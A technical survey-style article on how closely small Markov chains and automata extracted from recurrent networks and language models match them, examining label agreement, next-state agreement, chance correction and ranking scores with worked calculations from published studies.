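# Fidelity metrics for Markov abstractions of recurrent and language models

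## Markov abstractions and the ways they are scored

A Markov abstraction is a small finite-state model that stands in for a much larger neural network that processes sequences. The network may be a classifier that labels film reviews, a language model that writes text, or an agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools. The abstraction often has only a dozen or so states, with a probability for each move between them. A person can draw it on a page, and standard software can compute the chance of ever reaching a given state, which nobody can do with the network itself. Researchers have used these models to explain what a network does, to detect inputs crafted to fool it, and to monitor agents at work. All of these uses depend on the small model behaving like the network, and a fidelity metric measures how closely it does.

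### From a network to a chain

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory is a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Write $x_t$ for the element at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the hidden state after that step. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, give the general form as

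$$s_t = f(Ux_t + Ws_{t-1}),$$

where training fixes the matrices $U$ and $W$, and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. A third matrix turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. The hidden state in their experiments has 512 entries. In this simple form, whatever the network retains about earlier words has to sit in that vector, so it is a natural place to look for a state machine.

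A language model generates text by repeating one operation. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The program around it picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $y_0$ is therefore a product of step probabilities:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

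Most language models are transformers, which use the preceding text directly at every step instead of compressing it into one running vector. The internal vectors they compute at each token can still serve as the hidden state. For Llama-7b, a fairly small model, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) count 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each in *LUNA*, or 131,072 numbers per token.

A Markov chain is a much simpler object: a finite list of states and a table of probabilities for moving between them, with the rule that the next state depends only on the current one,

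$$P(X_{n+1}=j \mid X_n=i, X_{n-1}, \dots, X_1) = P(X_{n+1}=j \mid X_n=i).$$

A language model is, strictly speaking, already a Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) takes the whole text in the model's context window as the state. The vocabulary and the window are both finite, so the number of states is finite, and each new token moves the model from one state to the next. A toy model with two symbols and a window of three has 14 states, and its complete transition table fits in a figure. For GPT-3, the table has about $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries, compared with about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text. Because the exact chain is too large to inspect, an abstraction approximates the model with a smaller one.

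The basic recipe is short. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the hidden state at every step. Sort the recorded vectors into a finite number of groups, the abstract states. Each input now has a trace, the sequence of abstract states that the network visited while processing it. Count how often state $j$ comes directly after state $i$ across all the traces, call that $c_{ij}$, and divide by the row total:

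$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}.$$

The sorting step offers the most choice. K-means, a common method, places a fixed number of centres so that the vectors lie close to their nearest centre. Dong and colleagues use it on the assumption that nearby hidden states behave alike, and the experiments in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) found no clear benefit from two other clustering algorithms. Another method uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the vectors vary most, then cuts each direction into equal intervals, so that every cell of the resulting grid is an abstract state. *DeepCruiser* (2018) introduced a scheme of this kind for recurrent networks that can be adjusted to trade the size of the model against its precision. Song and colleagues offer both grids and clusters for language models. Abstractions of agents are usually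 built from a log of actions, without access to the vectors. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use the latest action as the state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) clusters numerical features of each step, while Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, have a language model propose names for categories of step, merge the near-duplicates and then label every step with one of the names.

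Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with a film review. They remove the filler words, which leaves the nine words "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". They then divide the network's hidden states into two groups, 0 and 1. The hidden state is in group 1 for the first three words and in group 0 from "fine" onwards, so the trace is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, followed by the label P for positive.

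They then learn a probabilistic automaton, a finite-state model whose transitions carry both a symbol and a probability, rather than only counting moves between groups. The symbols are the group numbers and the labels. The learning algorithm arranges all the traces in a tree, in which traces with the same beginning share a branch, and merges two nodes when they end in the same symbol and have similar futures. One group of hidden states can become several states of the automaton if what follows depends on how the network got there. The probabilities are still ratios of counts. If 80 traces begin with *a* and 50 of those continue with another *a*, that step gets probability 50/80, or 0.625. The trace of the film review leads to a state from which the automaton reaches "positive" with probability 0.8463 and "negative" with probability 0.1537, so the automaton classifies the review as positive.

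The automaton's input is the network's own trace, not the words of the review, so it can agree with the network more easily than a model that had to start from the text. Dong and colleagues state explicitly that they built it to interpret the network, not to predict labels by itself.

Markov chains built from agent runs tend to have few states, and some are learned from little data. Cho and colleagues obtain between 7 and 43 states on twelve public datasets. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, every run ends in one of two absorbing states, success or failure, which the chain never leaves once it enters. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learn each chain from 20 runs of a hacking agent, of at most 20 turns each, so each chain is based on at most 400 turns.

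Counting transitions always yields a chain, even if the network contains nothing that resembles one. Abdullah X (2026) tested the method in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* on small transformers trained on sequences from a four-state random process with a known transition table. He grouped the transformers' internal vectors by K-means, counted transitions on held-out sequences (ones not used to form the groups), and compared the resulting table with the true one. He measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and larger when they differ more. When each visible symbol strongly indicated the current state, the recovered table was fairly close to the true one, with an average divergence of 0.114, against 0.379 with shuffled state labels. When the symbols indicated little about the state, the figures were 0.360 and 0.367, so the method recovered almost nothing.

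An untrained transformer, used as a control, scored 0.120 in the easy setting. This complicates the good result, because it means most of the recovered structure came from the input sequences and the architecture. Training clearly helped only in an intermediate setting (0.221 against 0.271). X concludes that his evidence supports no state-machine claim about frontier language models. A Markov chain may still be a useful summary of such a model's behaviour, but it needs to be checked against the model.

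### Four families of score

The scores in use fall into four families. Agreement scores compare the decisions of the abstraction and the network, either the final label each gives an input or the next abstract state each moves to. Likelihood scores compare the probability that the abstraction assigns to a trace or symbol sequence with the network's own probability or its actual output. Coverage scores compare sets of states and transitions. Some measure how much of what appears in new data was already in the abstraction when it was built, and others measure how much of the abstraction a given test set visits. The fourth family repeats any of these comparisons on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the data behind the abstraction or are of a different kind.

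A good score in one family of metrics can accompany a useless score in another. Cho and colleagues report replay fitness, the average share of a run's steps for which the automaton has a matching transition, which measures how well old data covers new data. It was always at least 0.997 on held-out runs from the same dataset but fell to between 0.00 and 0.51 on runs from a different dataset, so it separates the two very well. Yet it did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, was about 0.50, which is chance level. This is not very surprising, because if nearly every run scores close to 1, the scores vary too little to identify failures. A classifier that used richer features of the same replays, including how improbable each step was, reached 0.94 on one dataset, so the automaton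 was of some help in detecting failures even though its fitness score was not.

### Fidelity to the network, accuracy on the task

Fidelity measures how closely an abstraction matches the network, while accuracy measures how closely the abstraction or the network matches the correct answers. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) treats the two as separate metrics for automata extracted from recurrent networks. The need for separate metrics is clearest when the network performs poorly, because an abstraction with high fidelity then reproduces the network's errors.

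One of the tasks in Dong and colleagues is to recognise strings of 0s and 1s in which both digits occur an even number of times. Their network labelled 74.5% of the test strings correctly, the automaton they extracted from it labelled 74.9% correctly, and the two agreed on 99.3%. There were 577 test strings, so these percentages imply that the network and automaton gave the same label to 573 strings, and that both were wrong on 144 of those. Of the four strings on which they differed, the automaton got three right and the network one. The automaton is poor at the task but a very good stand-in for the network, because it reproduces nearly all of the network's mistakes, which an analyst needs as much as the successes to predict what the network will do.

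A surrogate can also match a model's outputs closely but predict real outcomes much less well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model is not a Markov chain, but its fidelity is scored by the same logic. It captured 92% of the variance in the network's output but only 67% of the variance in real costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear regression fitted to the data. The 8% it missed was the part that made the network more accurate than linear regression, so whether a residue this small matters depends on what it consists of.

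Accuracy can also inflate fidelity. If a network and its abstraction are each right on 95% of a test set, they must agree on at least 90% of it, however differently they reach their answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found this effect between pairs of language models answering yes-or-no questions. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation between their confidence in "yes" was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among questions with one correct answer and 0.35 among those with the other. A good part of the overall correlation came from both models tending to answer correctly.

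One remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each class when the classes are very unequal in size. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI systems, describes work that does this. The method works as long as the test set contains some examples of each rare class.

### An example with three states

Suppose a network's hidden states fall into three abstract states: A (common), B (less common) and U (unsafe). The traces used to build the abstraction contain 1,000 transitions from A, of which 900 lead back to A and 100 lead to B. They also contain 100 transitions from B: 95 to A, 5 to B and none to U. Dividing by the row totals gives transition probabilities from A of 0.9 to A, 0.1 to B and 0 to U. For B, the estimate and the network's true behaviour are as follows.

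| Next state after B | Training count | Estimated probability | Network's true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 5 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The estimated chain can never reach U. The network can, once in every thousand departures from B.

The counting is correct, but the chance that 100 departures from B include no move to U is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.905, so roughly nine training sets in ten would lack the unsafe transition. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the analyst would need about 3,000 departures from B. Since B accounts for only one departure in eleven, that would take about 33,000 steps instead of 1,100.

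Cho and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a whole automaton. If runs are independent and each of $r$ transitions appears in a run with probability at least $p_{\min}$, then $\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln(r/\delta)$ runs are enough to see every transition with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the 51 transitions of a coding agent, with $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 693 runs. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$, it is ten times as many. The bound is difficult to use because $p_{\min}$ depends on the rarest transition, which the analyst may never have seen.

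The usual adjustments to the counts do not solve this problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one to every count before dividing, so that an exit absent from the data does not get probability zero. Applied to B, this gives the move to U a probability of 1/103, nearly ten times the true value. That figure reflects the added one and the number of departures, and it would be the same if the network moved to U once in a million times or never. Cho and colleagues instead delete any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. In the tenth of training sets that contain a move to U, there is nearly always just one, and this rule would remove it.

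The example also makes the generous assumption that U is on the list of states. An analyst who clusters hidden states from traces that never enter U has no vectors to form a cluster for U. When the network later reaches U, the abstraction will assign its hidden state to the nearest existing cluster, or to an empty cell if the analyst used a grid.

A fidelity score is usually an average over test inputs that resemble the training data, and in this example runs on such inputs stay almost entirely in A and B. Does that average carry any information about the runs that reach U?

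## Label and next-state agreement in automata extracted from text classifiers

The simplest such average is label agreement, the fraction of test inputs to which the network and the abstraction give the same label. The main studies date from 2018 to 2023 and concern recurrent networks that sort strings or short texts into a few classes. Language models have since replaced these networks for most purposes, but the experiments are still worth examining because they are small enough that we can convert the published percentages back into counts of individual inputs and see what the score leaves out.

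### Building an automaton to a requested fidelity

Dong and colleagues arrange the traces of K-means clusters in a tree, then merge its nodes into a small probabilistic automaton using an existing algorithm, AAlergia.

The merging test decides how much of the past the automaton remembers. Let $F(n)$ be the number of traces that pass through node $n$, and $P(n,\pi)$ the estimated probability that the sequence $\pi$ comes next. Two nodes $n$ and $n'$ merge if they end in the same symbol and if, for every $\pi$,

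$$|P(n,\pi)-P(n',\pi)| < \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon\log F(n)}{F(n)}}+\sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon\log F(n')}{F(n')}}.$$

The right-hand side is a tolerance for sampling noise, which shrinks as data accumulate. Dong and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 64, which makes the tolerance very large. If we take the formula as printed, with natural logarithms, the square root for a node is above 1 whenever between 2 and about 3,000 traces pass through it. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so such a node can merge with any other node that ends in the same symbol, however different their continuations are. The training sets contain between 619 and 8,528 traces, so few nodes start with more than 3,000, although counts grow as nodes merge. A node for an unusual history is therefore likely to merge with one for a common history.

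An outer loop chooses the number of clusters, $K$. It starts with $K=2$, builds an automaton, measures its fidelity on the training data and adds a cluster if the fidelity is below what the user asked for. It stops when the automaton meets the request or time runs out. Fidelity here is label agreement,

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}[\mathcal{A}(x)=R(x)],$$

where $T$ is a set of inputs, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the automaton's label for $x$, $R(x)$ is the network's label, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* had already defined the same share in 2018 and reported values from 0.40 to 1.00, for networks trained with four deliberately wrong labels, since a perfect network and a perfect automaton would agree trivially.

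### Scores against two other methods

Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, two common recurrent designs, on each of ten tasks, for a total of 20 networks. Seven of the tasks are the Tomita languages, a standard set of simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s, such as "no three 0s in a row". The eighth is recognising strings with balanced parentheses. The other two are labelling film reviews as positive or negative, one using 10,662 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and the other using 4,663 IMDB reviews of at most 50 words. They used a fifth of each dataset as the test set.

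They first compared their automata with a deterministic method from Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*. That method also clusters the hidden states, but it makes each cluster a state and keeps only the most frequent transitions. The probabilistic automata agreed with their networks far more often:

| Task | Probabilistic automaton | Deterministic baseline |
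|---|---|---|
| Tomita languages (average) | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 89% | 64% |
| IMDB | 96% | 62% |

Dong and colleagues attribute this gap to the probabilities, but some of it may come from a difference in inputs. Hou and Zhou's automaton reads the words of the text, so one wrong transition early in a review can leave it in the wrong state until the end. The probabilistic automaton receives the network's actual cluster at every step, so its errors cannot carry forward in this way. If Dong and colleagues ran the baseline in its original form, their comparison changes both the inputs and the use of probabilities.

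The second comparison was with the method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018). It builds on L\*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. The first requests the label of a particular string, which the network provides directly. The second checks whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network. This can't be determined exactly, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposal with a coarse clustering of the network's hidden states. Where the two differ, the network's label shows which is wrong, and the method either corrects the automaton or splits a cluster. This search can find mistakes that a test set misses.

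Once built, the L\*-based automata also read the raw string without help from the hidden states. They nevertheless averaged 98.4% agreement on the formal languages, against 95.0% for the probabilistic automata. On both review datasets, L\* extraction ran out of time after 400 seconds. L\* has to consider every possible next symbol from every state, and the Rotten Tomatoes vocabulary alone has 20,995 words. The probabilistic method therefore works on larger vocabularies, but it is not more faithful where both methods work.

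In this comparison, Dong and colleagues set a 99% fidelity target for their own method under the same time limit. Fidelity on test data averaged 94.29% over all 20 networks, and only three automata reached 99%. On IMDB, it was 95.28% for the LSTM and 85.53% for the GRU, compared with an average of 96% in the first comparison. The two comparisons chose the number of clusters differently, and on IMDB adding clusters sometimes lowered the agreement.

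### Which part of the automaton the score tests

A network of this kind computes its label from the last hidden state alone. The automaton is given the cluster containing that hidden state, so it already has most of the information needed to predict the label. It is unclear how much its transition probabilities add.

Dong and colleagues report that automata built from two clusters had five states on average: the start, one for each cluster and one for each label. Five is also the minimum, because nodes that end in different symbols cannot merge. In a five-state automaton of this kind, the predicted label depends only on the last cluster in the trace. A lookup table that gives each cluster the network's most common label for traces ending there would therefore agree with the network at least as often on the training data, without using any transitions.

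Larger automata can use more of the history. The IMDB automaton had 46 states with four clusters and 1,505 with ten, though Dong and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm failed to converge with ten. But the automaton for balanced parentheses had 13 states with ten clusters, which is again one per cluster plus the start and the labels. The lookup table would be an easy control in all of these cases. Dong and colleagues do not report one, so their 94% is mainly evidence that the clusters separate the labels well, and only weak evidence about the transitions.

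The same applies to *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a debugging tool, because its printed algorithm returns only the clusters and no transition table. Its 40-state abstractions agreed with their networks on 99.88% of toxic comments, 97.04% of Quora questions and 85.59% of news articles.

The automaton's probabilities matter for some uses, such as detecting adversarial texts. Dong and colleagues tried this with reviews altered slightly so that the network mislabels them. For each text, they divided the automaton's probability of reaching the label the network chose by its probability of reaching any other label. A low ratio suggests that the text was pushed just across the boundary between labels. They tested this on 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered texts. For the Rotten Tomatoes GRU, the AUROC rose from 0.68 with two clusters to 0.85 with ten, while label agreement improved only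 slightly. Across their models, they found no clear relation between detection and fidelity. Label agreement depends only on which label is more probable, so an automaton with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 scores the same as one with 0.99 and 0.01, even though the detector relies on that difference.

### Agreement on the network's mistakes

An analyst often wants an abstraction in order to predict where the network will go wrong. The overall score does not measure this, but with two labels the published figures are enough to work it out. If the network makes $w_R$ mistakes on the test set, the automaton makes $w_A$, and they disagree on $d$ inputs, then the number of mistakes they share is

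$$\frac{w_R+w_A-d}{2},$$

because every disagreement is a mistake by exactly one of them. For the IMDB LSTM, the network made 146 mistakes on 933 reviews, the automaton made 162, and they disagreed on 44. They therefore shared 132 mistakes. The same calculation for all four review networks gives:

| Network | Overall agreement | Where the network is right | Where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
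| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | 93.5% | 94.9% | 88.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GRU | 92.0% | 94.2% | 84.7% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 95.3% | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| IMDB, GRU | 85.5% | 88.7% | 68.7% |

In every row, agreement is lower on inputs the network misclassifies, and for the IMDB GRU it is 20 points lower. This is likely because the network's mistakes tend to lie near the boundary between the labels, where one cluster contains hidden states from both sides. The difference has little effect on the overall score because the network is right most of the time.

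These figures also carry sampling error. The IMDB LSTM and its automaton agreed on 889 of 933 reviews, a proportion of $\hat p = 0.9528$. If the reviews are independent draws from one source, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.9528 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9528\times 0.0472}{933}} = 0.9528\pm 0.0136,$$

or 93.9% to 96.6%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for proportions near 100%, runs from 93.7% to 96.5%. For the 146 reviews that the network got wrong, the simple interval is much wider, at roughly 86% to 95%. A class of input that makes up a thousandth of the data would contribute about one review to this test set, so the interval for that class would cover almost everything.

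The interval of 93.9% to 96.6% covers only variation from the random choice of test reviews, not variation from training, clustering or the choice of network. The GRU's automaton scored 85.5% on a test set of the same size, almost ten points lower. The interval therefore applies to one automaton from one network and does not estimate the method's expected fidelity on IMDB reviews.

### Agreement by chance

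Two models that ignore their inputs can still agree often if both favour the same label. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement, and let $a_k$ and $r_k$ be the shares of inputs to which the automaton and the network give label $k$. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k a_k r_k,$$

where $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the two chose labels independently at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Rotten Tomatoes has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If the models use the two labels about equally often, 93.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.87, and the 64% of the deterministic baseline corresponds to only 0.28.

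The correction could matter much more for Tomita 5, the language in which both digits occur an even number of times. The LSTM performs poorly on this language, and the automaton agrees with it 99.3% of the time. Whether that agreement shows that the automaton is a faithful copy depends on how the LSTM fails.

The test strings have lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28. Half of these lengths are odd, and a string of odd length cannot contain an even number of each digit, as the language requires. Half the strings of any given even length belong to the language. If the test set has about the same number of strings at most lengths, roughly a quarter of it belongs, and a network that rejected every string would score about 75%. The LSTM scored 74.5% and the GRU 75.4%. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU that labelled all their held-out strings correctly, so the language is not too hard for such networks.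 It seems quite possible that the networks of Dong and colleagues learned to reject nearly everything.

Dong and colleagues report that the network is right on 430 of 577 test strings, the automaton is right on 432, and the two agree on 573, or 99.3%. These figures do not show whether the automaton has captured a real rule or only the network's tendency to reject strings. Suppose that 144 of the test strings belong to the language, the network accepts only three strings, the automaton accepts only one other string, and none of the four belongs. This would produce the reported figures, but kappa would be about zero, and the automaton would have copied only the tendency to reject. If the network and automaton instead each accept around 200 strings and still disagree on four, label agreement is the same but kappa is about 0.98, and the automaton has captured a real, though mistaken, rule.

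The LSTM's training accuracy is slight evidence that it does not reject every string. Weiss and colleagues list 771 members of the language in their training set. If the 2,311 training strings of Dong and colleagues contain the same number, a network that rejected every string would score about 67% on them, and the LSTM scored 73.5%. It probably learned something about the shorter strings, which are more common in training, but may still reject almost all of the long ones in the test set.

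Tomita 2 has a similar problem. Its members are repetitions of "10", so there is only one of each even length, and almost any random string is a non-member. The automaton extracted from the LSTM agreed with it on 153 of 160 test strings (95.6%), but an automaton that rejected every string would probably do about as well.

A high agreement score can be informative even when the dataset is uneven. In the toxic-comment data that Wang and colleagues used, about 92% of the training comments belong to one class. If the network and abstraction assign labels in that proportion, their 99.88% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.99, because they disagree on only about one comment in 800. Kappa is less reliable when one label is very rare, since a handful of inputs then determines its value. The full table of counts for each pair of labels is more informative than either the agreement rate or kappa.

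Recent work still uses label agreement. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata whose transitions carry ranges of numbers, so the inputs need not come from a small alphabet. It reports 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita languages and on seven variants in which the digits become decimal numbers. The printed formula adds up disagreements, so the reported 100% must be its complement. For the original languages, the paper also separately counts the strings that only the automaton accepts and those that only the network accepts, and both counts are zero. The automata read the input itself, which makes this a harder test than the one Dong and colleagues used. But the networks classified at least 99.89% of strings correctly, so an automaton that simply recovered the correct language would score nearly as well.

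Work on transformers is at an earlier stage. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a formal reduction from the kind of transformer used in language models to automata with numerical weights on their transitions. No one has yet implemented the construction on real-world transformers, so there is no agreement score to compare.

### Next-state agreement

Label agreement checks one prediction per input. Next-state agreement checks every step, which makes it a more direct test of the transitions. Let $z_t$ be the abstract state that the network occupies at step $t$, and let $\hat P_{ij}$ be the abstraction's probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The abstraction predicts the most probable next state, and the score is the share of the $N$ observed moves that it gets right:

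$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j \hat P_{z_t j}=z_{t+1}\Big].$$

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, used two closely related scores. They trained about 500 recurrent networks on randomly generated languages. For each language, they knew the smallest deterministic automaton that recognises it and the automaton's state after every symbol. They then trained a decoder, a classifier that predicts the automaton's state from the network's hidden state. The decoder is accurate if the network tracks the same distinctions as the automaton.

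Their first score is decoding accuracy. Write $h_t$ for the network's hidden state, $q_t$ for the true state of the automaton, and $\alpha$ for a rule that merges some of the automaton's states into larger ones. If $\hat f$ is the decoder for the merged states and $D$ is the set of test strings, then

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w\in D}\frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{t=0}^{|w|-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(h_{t+1})=\alpha(q_{t+1})\big].$$

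The first score is the share of steps at which the decoded state is correct, averaged within each string and then over strings so that long strings do not dominate. It compares the two machines' states at the same step but does not check the transitions that led to them. The second score, transitional accuracy, checks transitions by replacing $q_{t+1}$ with the state the automaton would reach from the decoded state at step $t$ after reading one more symbol. This is essentially next-state agreement for a deterministic automaton that also reads the input.

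The networks tracked a coarser version of the automaton. Decoding accuracy was not very high for the original states but became high after a few merges. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, two states each read a run of letters in a different part of the address, and the network seemed to use the same region of its hidden space for both.

Merging also raises accuracy simply because there are fewer states to guess from, and with one state the accuracy is 100%. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared random merges with their own, which they chose one at a time for the best accuracy, and theirs did better. Any study that reports next-state agreement for a small abstraction needs a control of this kind.

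Clustering adds a further difficulty because it derives the states themselves from the data. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) examines whether clustering recovers the true finite-state structure. It cites an earlier observation by Zeng and Smyth that clusters become unstable when the hidden states come from longer sequences. An abstraction might then predict the next cluster correctly on short inputs, but the same clusters might represent something different on long ones.

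Even with good clusters, a high score is easy to achieve if the network tends to stay in the same cluster. On the nine-word film review from Dong and colleagues, the network changes cluster only once, at the word "fine", so a rule that always predicts no change gets seven of the eight transitions right.

An abstraction can score high on next-state agreement even if its transition probabilities are wrong. Suppose a network has two abstract states, A and B. It moves from A to B with probability 0.01 and from B to A with probability 0.6, so in the long run it spends 98.4% of its steps in A. An abstraction with the correct probabilities always predicts A and scores 98.4%, and so does any other abstraction in which A is the most probable next state from both states.

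If the abstraction put the probability of moving from A to B at 0.3, thirty times too high, A would still be the most probable next state from both A and B, so the predictions and the score would not change. The chain would spend a third of its time in B, whereas the network spends 1.6% there. An underestimate would not change the score either. With a probability of zero, the chain would never move from A to B but would still score 98.4%.

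Cohen's kappa is zero for all three chains, as it should be, since each predicts A whatever the current state. Their accuracy on the steps where the network enters B is also zero. Because all three make identical predictions, neither measure separates the accurate chain from the other two, and only a score that uses the chains' probabilities can do so.

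## Next-symbol and likelihood agreement with recurrent language models

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next symbol at each step, so comparing probabilities is natural. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extracted probabilistic automata from recurrent language models. Their scores use only the order in which an automaton ranks the symbols, whereas likelihood scores use the probabilities it assigns.

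### Building the automaton from queries

Each state of these automata has one distribution over next symbols, including a stop symbol that ends the string, and each symbol leads to exactly one next state.

The method adapts L\*, the query algorithm that the same researchers had applied to classifiers, and the automaton again reads the raw string. Each query now returns the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it, rather than a label. The probability of the whole string would be less useful because it shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, so all long strings would look alike.

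The algorithm records the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. The first columns are the single symbols, so a row starts out as the network's next-symbol distribution after that prefix. A recurrent network can produce a slightly different distribution after every prefix, and exact matching would create new states without end. The algorithm therefore treats the rows of two prefixes $u$ and $v$ as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance $t$, usually 0.1:

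$$\max_s |O(u,s)-O(v,s)|\le t,$$

where $O(u,s)$ is the entry for prefix $u$ and continuation $s$.

Two prefixes can have the same next-symbol probabilities but different probabilities after further symbols. In a worked example from Weiss and colleagues, the symbols *a*, *b* and stop have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 both at the start of a string and after *aa*. If another *a* follows, the probabilities change to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 for one of these prefixes and stay the same for the other. Their algorithm then adds a column that separates the two prefixes.

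Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. For example, 0.50 can match 0.58 and 0.58 can match 0.66 even though 0.50 does not match 0.66. The algorithm handles this by splitting its groups of prefixes until every pair in a group matches and each symbol leads from one group to only one group. Each group becomes a state, and the state's probabilities are averages over the group's prefixes, weighted towards those the network is more likely to produce. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) avoids the problem by comparing distributions with an equivalence relation, which is transitive by definition.

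To check the result, Weiss and colleagues draw up to 500 strings from the network and from the automaton, and compare the two next-symbol distributions after every prefix. If they find a gap larger than $t$, they add that string to the table and repeat the process. Otherwise they accept the automaton.

The tolerance is looser than it looks because it limits only the gap on each single symbol. Weiss and colleagues call the largest such gap the total variation distance, but that term normally means the largest gap over any set of symbols. Suppose one distribution over 20 symbols gives 0.1 to each of the first ten, and another gives 0.1 to each of the last ten. Their total variation distance in the usual sense is 1 because they have no symbol in common, but no single probability differs by more than 0.1, so the algorithm could merge them at a tolerance of 0.1. On one language with 20 symbols,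 that tolerance led the algorithm to accept a single-state automaton, which makes the same prediction whatever it has read.

The method also deliberately leaves out unlikely continuations. In most of the experiments, a new prefix got a row only if the network gave its last symbol a probability of at least 1%. Weiss and colleagues explain that networks rarely learn a probability of exactly zero, so following every unlikely symbol could add many "junk" states. The automaton still gives a rare symbol a small probability, because it averages the network's own values, but it then moves to an existing state that is only an approximate match. Its predictions after a rare symbol may therefore be wrong even if the probability it gives that symbol is accurate.

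### Word error rate and ranking gain

Weiss and colleagues define word error rate as the share of steps at which the automaton and the network have different most probable next symbols. It is zero for a perfect match.

Their other score, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), compares the top $k$ symbols. Let $a_1,\dots,a_k$ be the symbols that the automaton ranks highest after a prefix $w$, let $b_1,\dots,b_k$ be the network's, and let $p$ be the network's probability. Then

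$$\text{NDCG}_k=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{k}p(a_n\mid w)/\log_2(n+1)}{\sum_{n=1}^{k}p(b_n\mid w)/\log_2(n+1)}.$$

The score is 1 if the network and the automaton rank the symbols the same way, but it can stay high when they don't. If the network gives two symbols probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the automaton ranks them in the opposite order, the score is still 0.91. The single-state automaton scored 0.891, although its top symbol was wrong at 37.6% of steps.

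Weiss and colleagues compared their method with n-grams and a spectral method. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from counts of what followed the previous $n-1$ symbols, so it is a Markov chain whose states are short windows of text. The spectral method arranges the network's values for many strings in a matrix, approximates that matrix with a simpler one, and derives a weighted automaton from the approximation. The automaton's outputs may not be valid probabilities, so Weiss and colleagues did not report perplexity, a likelihood score.

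They trained ten networks on languages from SPiCe, a competition in next-symbol prediction, and three on languages that require memory of the whole string. Some of the results, with word error rate first and NDCG second, are:

| Language | Query method | Spectral | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1 | 0.093 / 0.971 | 0.319 / 0.909 | 0.337 / 0.897 |
| SPiCe 2 | 0.080 / 0.972 | 0.263 / 0.893 | 0.278 / 0.894 |
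| SPiCe 4 | 0.301 / 0.829 | 0.453 / 0.727 | 0.099 / 0.968 |
| SPiCe 14 | 0.442 / 0.716 | 0.531 / 0.653 | 0.079 / 0.977 |
| Nine-state cycle | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.129 / 0.966 |
| Parity of 0s and 1s | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.189 / 0.991 |

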